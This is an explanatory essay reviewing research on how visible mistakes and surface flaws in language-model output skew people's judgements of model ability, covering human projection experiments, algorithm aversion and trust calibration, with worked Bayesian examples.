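# How surface flaws in AI output distort human estimates of model capability

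## What surface flaws are and why people judge ability by them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write essays, computer code and answers to almost any question. Most people judge what these systems can do by reading their output, which often has faults that a reader notices within seconds, from a broken table to a wrong answer to a question a child could answer. A fault like this may be a sign that the model is weak, but it may also reveal little about the model's ability, because models combine skills and failings in ways that people seldom do.

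For example, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of 544 elementary questions, includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. By then, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest and had helped produce a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

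Across the whole test, the problem was mostly inconsistency. The five best models score 100% if one success counts as solving a task, but average 85.8% if they must be right every time, over repeated runs and close variants of the question. The top score on that stricter count was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. These figures do not measure how models handle easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on social media and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong and the mistake looked absurd given that model's reputation.

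Slips like these spread online, and readers draw conclusions from them. Early in 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that nearly every major model failed. According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, sceptics on social media took the answers as confirming that AI is not so intelligent.

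The car wash answer is a surface flaw, a defect that anyone can see without checking the hard part of the work. Surface flaws include formatting faults, wordiness, slips on something easy, and tells, which are habits of wording or layout that mark a text as machine-written. A substantive error is a mistake in the content that makes the work wrong or unusable, whether or not it is easy to see. One defect can be both, as the miscounted mugs were for someone who needed the count. Whether the miscount is also evidence about the model's mathematics is a separate question, which depends on the difference between capability and performance. Capability is the best a model can do on a task under good conditions, while performance is what it did on one occasion, under the conditions at the time. Elicitation means closing that gap through better prompting, tools or further training.

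### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction. Noam Chomsky introduced it to linguistics in 1965, using "competence" for what a speaker knows and "performance" for what the speaker does with that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone comparing people with machines needs it too. A native speaker of English will occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", and nobody concludes that the speaker cannot conjugate the verb. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for where they will land. Yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so they have some expectation that things fall, and may drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

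Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticize researchers for applying this reasoning to language models in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that does well really has the ability, but seldom ask whether a model that does badly might have it anyway. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental to that ability may have caused it.

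In one case, from 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the bare task. When Lampinen later added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. In a second case, a small experimental model read a sentence about glow sticks that would not fit into jars and had to pick which of the two was too big. The same model, given the same question, favoured the jars after a few internal steps of computation and correctly favoured the glow sticks after more steps.

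Linguists excuse human slips as noise when they describe what speakers know, but may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before crediting it with the same knowledge. To avoid this double standard, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) proposes that researchers either discount some of the models' slips as well or count human slips under matched conditions.

A determined defender can blame any failure on the conditions. Firestone gives an example of how to guard against this. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because he still failed without the suspected obstacle, a real lack of competence is the better explanation.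 Language models can be tested the same way, by removing the suspected obstacle and running the task again. A casual reader of one chatbot answer almost never does this.

### Why the surface is a better guide to people than to models

Readers judge ability by the surface of a text because this usually works with human writers. An engineer who writes a clear, tidy report has generally had the training and taken the care that sound calculations also need. Checking the calculations might take a day and reading the prose takes ten minutes, so it is reasonable to judge the calculations by the prose.

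*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes two fallacies that arise when readers apply the habit to machines. The first, "good at language -> good at thought", is the belief that whatever produces long, coherent text must have rich knowledge and powers of reasoning. The second, "bad at thought -> bad at language", is its logical counterpart, and critics commit it when they cite a model's poor common sense as proof that it is a poor model of language. A third inference, from bad language to bad thought, is the most relevant to surface flaws, and the paper's evidence counts against it as well. People with global aphasia, a severe language impairment that usually follows a stroke, may have almost no words left and still play chess, do arithmetic and handle complicated social situations.

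Language and thought can be separate even in people, but this happens rarely enough that people still judge one by the other, whereas it is common in language models. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to get things done in the world and draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. Training a model to predict the next word reliably produces formal competence. Functional competence improves less evenly, and developers have turned to more specialised training to get it. Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of early 2024 had near-human grammar but uneven functional competence. Progress in mathematics has since made the second judgment outdated, though models' abilities are still uneven. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle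 Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, uses the common term "jagged intelligence" for this irregular boundary between what AI can and cannot do, which means powerful systems still make basic mistakes.

Surface quality is therefore a less reliable sign of ability, because a weak model can write clean prose and a strong one can get a simple question about a car wash wrong.

Some writers go further and hold that a model's polish is no evidence of understanding at all. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body, and whose explanations would still sound right. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues had 50 people and six models rate the credibility of news sources. The models often reached verdicts similar to people's, but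 they relied on patterns in language to justify them, while people cited facts and past events. He is right to warn about readers who mistake fluency for truth, but his larger conclusion, that models cannot represent truth in the first place, does not follow from the experiment. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing an ability because the machine's method differs from the human one. They would ask instead whether the method is general enough to work on new cases.

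### How much one flaw should count

A small calculation makes the difference between people and models concrete. Suppose a judge gives even odds that a worker is strong. Strong workers show a certain flaw in 10% of their pieces and weak workers in 60%. The judge sees the flaw. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two rates:

1/1 × 0.10/0.60 = 1/6

Odds of one to six are a probability of one in seven, so the judge's estimate of the chance that the worker is strong falls from 50% to about 14%.

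Now suppose the worker is a language model, and that strong models show the flaw 40% of the time and weak ones 50%. The ratio is 0.40/0.50, so the odds that the model is strong become four to five, or about 44%. A judge who keeps using the human rates will still say 14%, a distortion of 30 percentage points. The model rates also give the right estimate for a piece without the flaw.

| | Flaw rate, strong | Flaw rate, weak | Chance of "strong" after a flawed piece | Chance of "strong" after a clean piece |
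|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10% | 60% | 14% | 69% |
| Language model | 40% | 50% | 44% | 55% |

The rates are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. The ratio between the rates matters, not how bad the flaw looks. The last column shows the opposite error, in which a judge who applies human rates to a clean piece from a model will say 69% when the correct figure is 55%.

Repeated flaws make the misjudgment worse. If a reader sees three flawed pieces in a row and treats them as independent evidence, the probability that the writer is strong is less than 0.5% using the flaw rates for humans, but about 34% using the rates for models. Even 34% is probably too low, because a model with a fixed habit will keep repeating it, so the third appearance adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

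A harsh judgment can be correct. If strong models showed some flaw one-sixth as often as weak ones, 14% would be correct for models too. The mistake is applying the human ratio to models without checking it. That is a form of human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI.

### Two mistakes, and how people treat machines that err

People who judge ability by surface flaws can underestimate the maker of a flawed piece or overestimate the maker of a polished one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two related errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human-like qualities into a model's output too easily. "Anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form.

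Overestimating an AI system and underestimating it need not be equally harmful. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI system. A worker who overrates the system puts too little effort into each project, and over some range total output falls as the system becomes more capable. A worker who underrates it puts too much effort into each project, and output still rises as the system improves, but more slowly. These results come from a mathematical model rather than workplace observations. For someone deciding whether an AI model is dangerous, underestimating it could well be the worse mistake, because a dangerous model could then be judged safe.

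Avoiding both mistakes is usually called trust calibration, which means matching a person's reliance on a system to how often the system is right. Because models are much better at some tasks than others, reliance has to be calibrated for each task. Someone who trusts a model moderately with everything may be relying on it too little for code and too much for counting mugs.

The best-known evidence that visible mistakes disrupt this match predates chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the basic version, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted the class percentiles of real business students. A statistical model made the same predictions. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to see 15 rounds of results from the model, themselves, both or neither. Everyone then chose whether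 their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90–97% larger on a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a person make errors did not make participants less willing to bet on that person. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's.

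Dietvorst and colleagues studied reactions to bad forecasts, not surface flaws. A bad forecast bears directly on forecasting ability, but a clumsy sentence may be unrelated to the ability being judged. Still, if people overreact to relevant errors, there is little reason to expect them to be more restrained about irrelevant ones.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and guessed again. Participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the label said it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it said people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The experimenters also asked 119 researchers to predict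 the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected participants to favor the human advice.

The two findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and in the 2015 studies, too, people who had seen no results chose to rely on the model more often than on themselves. People seem to trust a machine at first and to trust it less once they see it make an error. But Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. They also found that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight from the start than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

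## Mistakes on easy tasks: the maths and parenting-chatbot experiments

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, two economists then at Harvard, ran the most direct test of how silly mistakes affect people's estimates of an AI. Their February 2025 paper, *Human Learning about AI*, reports two experiments with school maths problems and one with a chatbot for parents. It traces the effect to human projection, the habit of judging what is hard for an AI by what is hard for people. Someone who projects will lose a lot of confidence in a chatbot that fails at something a child can do, and gain too much in one that solves something most adults cannot. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists the study as a working paper.

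### How one failure changes an estimate of ability

Dreyfuss and Raux take their account of how people judge one another from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to score standardized tests. In this "ability model", everyone has a single level of ability in a subject and every task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. There is one further condition, which produces the main result: a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one. (The paper's formal statement has the inequality for failures the wrong way round, but its predictions need the direction given here.)

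A standard curve from test scoring meets all these conditions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose a strong solver has ability 2 and a weak one has ability 0, while an easy task has difficulty −1 and a hard task has difficulty 2. The strong solver gets the easy task right 95% of the time and the weak one 73%. On the hard task the figures are 50% and 12%. An observer who gives even odds that a solver is strong then sees the solver fail the easy task. Strong solvers do this 4.7% of the time and weak ones 26.9%, so the chance that the solver is strong becomes

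0.047 / (0.047 + 0.269) = 0.15

After a failure on the hard task, the same calculation gives 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.88), or 36%. Both failures lower the observer's estimate, but the failure on the easy task lowers it much more.

This is sound reasoning about people. Now suppose the solver is an AI for which both tasks have a difficulty of 0.5. A strong AI fails each task 18% of the time and a weak one 62%, so the observer's estimate should fall to 23% after a failure on either task.

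| What the observer sees | Chance of "strong", using human difficulty | Chance of "strong", using the AI's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the easy task | 15% | 23% |
| Failure on the hard task | 36% | 23% |
| Success on the easy task | 57% | 68% |
| Success on the hard task | 81% | 68% |

An observer who assumes that this AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do will judge it too harshly when it fails an easy task and too generously when it succeeds at a hard one. The observer also errs in the other two rows, by forgiving a hard failure too readily and giving too little credit for an easy success, though people probably notice these errors less.

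Projection can also be partial. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

With λ at one half, the easy failure in the example lowers the estimate to 18% and the hard failure lowers it to 29%. The paper attributes λ to limited information. People start by guessing that a task is as hard for the AI as it is for them, then adjust as they pick up evidence about the AI. The noisier that evidence, the less they adjust and the closer λ stays to 1. If this is right, people with more experience of a system should project less.

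### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to school maths

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks that were not equally difficult for humans and AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from a school test, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study. More than half came from the eighth-grade test, and the rest from fourth grade and high school. Adults recruited online attempted samples of the problems, and Dreyfuss and Raux measured a problem's difficulty for humans by the share who got it wrong. People got about 95% of the easiest tenth right and about 21% of the hardest tenth.

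In August 2023 the researchers gave each problem to ChatGPT 3.5 once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. It failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty for people, so it did much better than people on the hard problems but worse on the easy ones.

A new group of 222 participants then predicted whether a randomly chosen person had answered these problems correctly, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave a percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had got each one right, with a small payment for accuracy. The researchers never mentioned difficulty, and they told the ChatGPT group nothing about human test-takers.

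For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, participants lowered their estimate of a random person's success rate by about 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's by about 3.2 points. ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by only about 1 point, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's overall score was 80%, two points too low. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when it actually solved close to 80% at every level of difficulty. Their estimates explained 39% of the variation in human results and 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much better participants predicted human results, because those results were averages over dozens of people, while ChatGPT had only one attempt at each problem.

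The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people think machines are better at maths in general and so expect fewer failures at any level of difficulty, rather than because they project only half as much as they could. Dreyfuss and Raux found evidence for this when they compared the ChatGPT group with the most optimistic tenth of the people predicting human results. The slopes almost matched, at 3.2 and 3.5 points. People who think equally highly of a solver seem to lower their estimates at about the same rate as problems get harder, whether the solver is a person or a machine.

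#### After a failure or a success

The second half of the experiment measured how participants revised their estimates. Each participant estimated a solver's performance on one very hard problem, saw how the same solver had done on a different problem, and then estimated its performance on the first one again. The different problem was either very easy or very hard for people, and the solver had either solved it or failed. This resembles the situation of a user who sees a chatbot make a silly mistake and wonders whether to trust it with serious work.

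The results went in the predicted direction. In the ChatGPT group, the fitted slopes imply that failing an easy task lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than failing a hard one, and that solving a hard task raised it by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. For human solvers, the corresponding gaps were about 11 and 16 points.

Failure on an easy problem had a modest effect, and success on a hard one had more than twice as much. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest this may be partly because participants also generalise directly between similar problems, and an easy problem is not much like the hard one they had to predict. This would weaken the effect of an easy failure and strengthen that of a hard success. The results are somewhat uncertain because the researchers replaced participants who misunderstood the task, and more people misunderstood it after seeing ChatGPT fail. The final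 sample in those conditions may therefore be a little more careful than the public.

### What changes with newer models and more experienced users

The gap that Dreyfuss and Raux found between ChatGPT 3.5's actual scores and people's expectations does not carry over to current systems. ChatGPT 3.5 is very old for an AI model, and GPT-4 already got nearly all of these problems right. When a model fails so rarely, people have little to misjudge about its ability at school maths, and a user today would rarely see the mistakes on easy problems that the experiment relied on.

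The finding about people depends much less on the age of the model. Participants' estimates followed how hard the tasks are for humans, although nobody had told them to consider this, and a better ChatGPT would not have changed the estimates they gave before seeing any of its answers. The mismatches still occur, but on other tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture.

The sample is dated too, since only 24% of participants in the updating experiment had ever interacted with an AI system. On Dreyfuss and Raux's account of λ, people with so little evidence about AI should project heavily and today's regular users should project less, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much less.

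*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides some evidence of projection with a later model and a different kind of task. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when making decisions on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment tested choices rather than right and wrong answers, so it supports the general claim about projection but not the specific claim about easy mistakes.

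### Using an AI for everything or nothing

A single surprising answer might matter little if people corrected their estimates as they saw more answers. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore worked out what a manager who projects would do after watching an AI for a long time. The manager has one easy kind of task and one hard kind, and can assign each to people or to the AI.

In their second maths experiment, people succeed on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI succeeds on 66% of both. The best arrangement is to use people for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones. Suppose the manager starts with that arrangement. The AI's 66% on hard tasks is far above the human 23%, so the manager concludes that it has much more ability than people. On the curve given earlier, a solver with that much ability should succeed on about 96% of the easy tasks, so the manager gives the AI those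 as well.

The AI now fails a third of the easy tasks. The manager still assumes it has a single ability level, so they look for the level that best fits its results on both easy and hard tasks. At that level, the AI would succeed on about 90% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones. Both figures are wrong, but they are higher than the human rates, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything.

The opposite happens with a weaker AI. If it succeeds on 40% of both easy and hard tasks, it is still a better choice than a human for the hard ones. But because it fails many easy tasks, the manager comes to believe it is less able than a human and stops using it altogether. The manager then gets no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

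Dreyfuss and Raux prove the general result for a manager who projects fully. Using the AI for only one kind of task is never stable, even when that is the best choice. Using it for nothing is always stable, because the manager then learns nothing about it. With this particular curve, using it for everything is stable when the AI's two success rates add up to more than the human's two. In an extension where the technology improves over time, the manager adopts the AI too late and then uses it for too much.

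This theory describes someone who cannot learn that the AI has an unusual pattern of strengths. A real manager could notice the pattern by tracking results separately for each kind of task, so we need experiments to test whether people behave as the theory predicts.

#### "Morgan" and the black box

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people a series of 60 maths problems with the success rates above. Half had a blue border and a "grade school" label, and the other half had a green border and a "high school" label. For each problem, participants chose a person or the AI to solve it, saw whether their choice succeeded, and earned three cents if it did. At the end, they made one decision, with more money at stake, about who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

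Dreyfuss and Raux varied only how they presented the AI. Some participants saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and displayed its sample answer as if typing it. The others saw a "black box", described without any reference to humans. The researchers expected the human-like presentation to encourage people to assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for the AI.

| Final decision | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
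|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.016 and p = 0.046), but the groups were small, and the first row amounts to about 20 people against 9. In an earlier sample of 309 people, participants were also less likely to use the AI for everything when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. The researchers attributed this to participants misjudging which colour was harder for people, and added the school-level labels for the second sample. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better decisions still comes only from the smaller sample.

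The participants' own estimates complicate the result. By the end of the 60 problems, those who had worked with Morgan put its success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones. These estimates are close to the true rates and far from the 90% and 42% that full projection would produce, so on average participants had learned that the AI's results did not depend on how hard a problem was for people. They still slightly overrated Morgan on the easy problems and underrated people on them, so the two looked about equal. This alone could lead many participants to use Morgan for everything.

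The black box group gave the AI lower estimates from the start and finished at 61% on the easy problems, so the plainer presentation may have helped partly by lowering confidence in general. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial estimates to check this, and the difference in full adoption remained. They also found in the first sample that participants who rated Morgan highly on easy problems tended to rate it highly on hard ones, while final estimates for the black box showed no reliable link between the two. This would be expected if a human-like presentation encourages people to think of the AI as having a single ability.

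Still, the researchers chose success rates that made overuse the likely mistake. In that setting, anything that lowers confidence in the AI will tend to improve decisions. They did not test whether a plain presentation would also help people who use an AI too little, as it should if the theory is right.

### Absurd answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment is the closest to everyday use, and the only one that separates how bad a mistake is from how silly it looks. It used Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website the economist Emily Oster created for parents and people expecting children. Dewey uses a numerical measure of text similarity to match each question to the closest one in a prepared stock, then displays the answer attached to that match instead of writing a new one. The site's staff have checked every answer in advance, so Dewey's mistakes are usually sensible answers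 to a different question from the one the user asked.

Some of these mismatches are understandable and others are bizarre. One parent asked which car seat was best and got advice on where in the car to install one. Another asked essentially the same question and got a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps anyone choose a car seat, but a distracted person might give the first, and hardly anyone would give the second.

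Dreyfuss and Raux built five such pairs from real conversations. They read about 2,200 exchanges to find questions with the same meaning that Dewey had misunderstood in different ways. One group of parents rated how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5. Another group estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question as Dewey had. The researchers kept pairs whose answers had the same median usefulness, always 1 or 2, but clearly different reasonableness ratings.

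The main experiment involved 905 people in the United States who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive. Everyone read three good answers from Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Each useless answer came from a pair, and 451 participants saw the more reasonable answer in each pair while the other 454 saw the less reasonable one. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. At the end, they could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles.

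Both groups lost confidence after the useless answers, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the absurd ones. After a single absurd answer, their estimate of Dewey's accuracy was about 14 percentage points below the other group's, even though both groups had just read the same three good answers. Their trust ratings also fell by 75% more.

Participants' later behaviour followed the same pattern. In the group that saw absurd mistakes, 39% chose the link to the chatbot, against 49% in the other group (p = 0.005). Dreyfuss and Raux then matched internet addresses to see who asked Dewey a question within three weeks, and found that 1.3% of the first group had, against 3.3% of the second, or about 6 people against 15. The effect on the choice of link is fairly secure, but the effect on later use rests on very few people (p = 0.045). A 2026 experiment with diagrams found no such effect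 on use.

The pairs were well but not perfectly matched on usefulness. In all five, the more reasonable answer was rated slightly more useful on average, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, and adjusting for usefulness changed the result little. A gap that small is unlikely to account for a 14-point difference in beliefs, though it may have contributed a little.

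It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they were, because Dewey measures similarity differently from people and is usually accurate despite its strange errors. Parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. But this shows only that a good system can make absurd errors. If better matching methods make fewer absurd errors, then an absurd error is evidence about the method's quality, and some extra loss of confidence is justified. Settling this would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those with the strangest mistakes are also the least accurate. The experiment does establish that people treat absurdity as strong evidence without having made that comparison.

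In an interview with Zaino (2025), in *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggested that developers who train chatbots on human ratings might give extra weight to avoiding the mistakes that damage trust most, as well as maximizing the number of good answers. This would probably keep users from abandoning a useful system. But it could also make a system look more reliable without making it right more often, since a parent given the wrong kind of car seat advice is no better informed than one given a list of baby foods.

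### When a silly mistake is good evidence

Judging an AI by human difficulty is a mistake only where the AI's difficulties differ from people's. They differed much less for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which Dreyfuss and Raux also tested on the 414 maths problems. Its success rate fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, nearly the same slope that participants expected from ChatGPT. Someone who projected human difficulty onto Bard would have been too optimistic about its overall score, but roughly right about how much worse it did on harder problems. For Bard, as for a person, failing an easy problem would therefore have been a worse sign than failing a hard one.

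Users can seldom tell in advance which kind of system they have, so Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A person who knows almost nothing about an AI has to start from some assumption, and it is reasonable to start from how hard tasks are for humans. Learning the AI's ability on each task separately avoids the error but takes far more observations, and someone who did this might go a long time without using a helpful tool. Projection is harmful when people keep relying on it after better evidence has become available.

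Dreyfuss and Raux apply the same reasoning to people, using the example of a non-native speaker who makes basic grammatical mistakes. A listener who judges these as a native speaker's mistakes may conclude that the speaker is poorly educated, even though the rules are not basic for someone who learned the language as an adult.

Projection can also make people too optimistic about AI or too pessimistic, depending on what they have seen it do. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this could help explain why some experiments find algorithm aversion and others find the opposite. In their maths experiment, the larger reaction was to successes on hard problems. A user who has watched a chatbot solve a difficult equation may therefore trust it too much with simple arithmetic, and will have less reason to check the answer than someone who has just seen it fail.

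## Whether people learn a model's strengths by watching it

A wrong first impression of a model is hard to correct because the next task is often unlike the last. Someone who has watched a chatbot summarise a report may have to decide whether to trust it with a contract. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot infer where it is reliable. Three research teams have tested how people generalise from what they have seen a model do.

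### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that turns what a person has seen a model do into a belief about what else it can do. Suppose a person sees how model f answered question x′. The function gives the probability, b(x | x′, f), that the person then assigns to f answering a different question x correctly. Subtracting the person's earlier estimate gives the change in belief:

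change = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

People who see a model answer college physics questions may expect it to do elementary maths, but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to give a model to do, so a better model can produce worse results. Suppose model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who tries A sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, while a user who tries B concludes that it is good at maths and gives it everything, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

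| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | What the user gives it | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Arithmetic | 100% |
| Model B | Right | Wrong | Right | All three | 67% |

Model B can do everything that A can, but if its user asks equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of the answers are wrong. Whether that user is worse off than A's depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point, A's user earns one point from one arithmetic question. B's user earns two points from one question of each kind, minus the points lost for the wrong answer. B is therefore the worse tool only if a wrong answer loses more than one point.

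#### What changes people's minds

To see how people generalise in practice, Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from two benchmarks for language models. The questions covered 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model.

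In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most answers did not change anyone's beliefs. To find pairs that would, the researchers ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the 10% it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 examples, including 492 pairs kept for testing.

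BERT predicted fairly well which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one test pair that had changed them and one that had not, it ranked the first higher 81% of the time. A simple model given only whether the earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's generalisations are therefore partly predictable from what the questions are about.

Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about how the model would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained their response by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question". This is consistent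 with human projection, though Vafa and colleagues warn that such interpretations of single examples do not always hold.

A small follow-up tested whether these generalisations were accurate. Participants knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which were which. When the answers came from a person, the more confident participants were that the next answer would be right, the more often it was. For AI systems, the link between confidence and results was less clear. The follow-up used only chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and the human answers came from 15 people. In one example from the main survey, participants who saw a model correctly track football players as they swapped positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

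#### Larger models and costly mistakes

Vafa and colleagues also compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual answers of eight language models of the time. Their score rewards belief in a model when it is right and doubt when it is wrong:

- if the model is right, score = belief
- if the model is wrong, score = α × (1 − belief)

The weight α sets how much wrong answers count. It is 1 for a user who relies on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for a user who wants to be 99% sure it is right. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

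When the user wanted to be 50% sure, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, at 0.466. GPT-4 still led at 90%, but at 99% it came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is weak. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The two figures mean that the simulated user gave each model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so GPT-4 and Alpaca barely differed. Rescaling also removes GPT-4's main advantage, that it got fewer questions wrong. A user who wants to be 99% sure of a correct answer would not normally rely on a model they give a 60% chance of being right.

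The ranking is now only of historical interest, because all eight models are obsolete and current ones would get most of these questions right. The mechanism could still apply to newer models on harder tasks. A more capable model gives users more right answers, which raise their expectations and may leave them less prepared for the remaining errors.

### Easy and hard errors in diagrams

Participants in that survey saw one answer at a time and had no money at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 US adults ten results to learn from and then asked them to bet on the next ones.

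Participants watched an AI tool turn written instructions into diagrams of connected boxes. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a feature such as a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, and the experimenters put the failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants predicted each result before seeing it, earned ten cents for each correct prediction, and afterwards saw a summary that included the error rate.

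They could then use the tool to make new diagrams from their own instructions, and each success earned 50 cents. But first they had to bid for the right to use it. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid decides only whether people buy, and not what they pay, they do best by bidding exactly what the opportunity is worth to them. For someone who cares only about average winnings, this is

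bid = chance of success × $0.50

Participants bid $0.27 on average after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. By this formula, the bids imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although participants had seen the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. More errors reduced use, but bids fell much less than the tool's success rate. Some participants may have disliked risk or doubted their ability to write good instructions.

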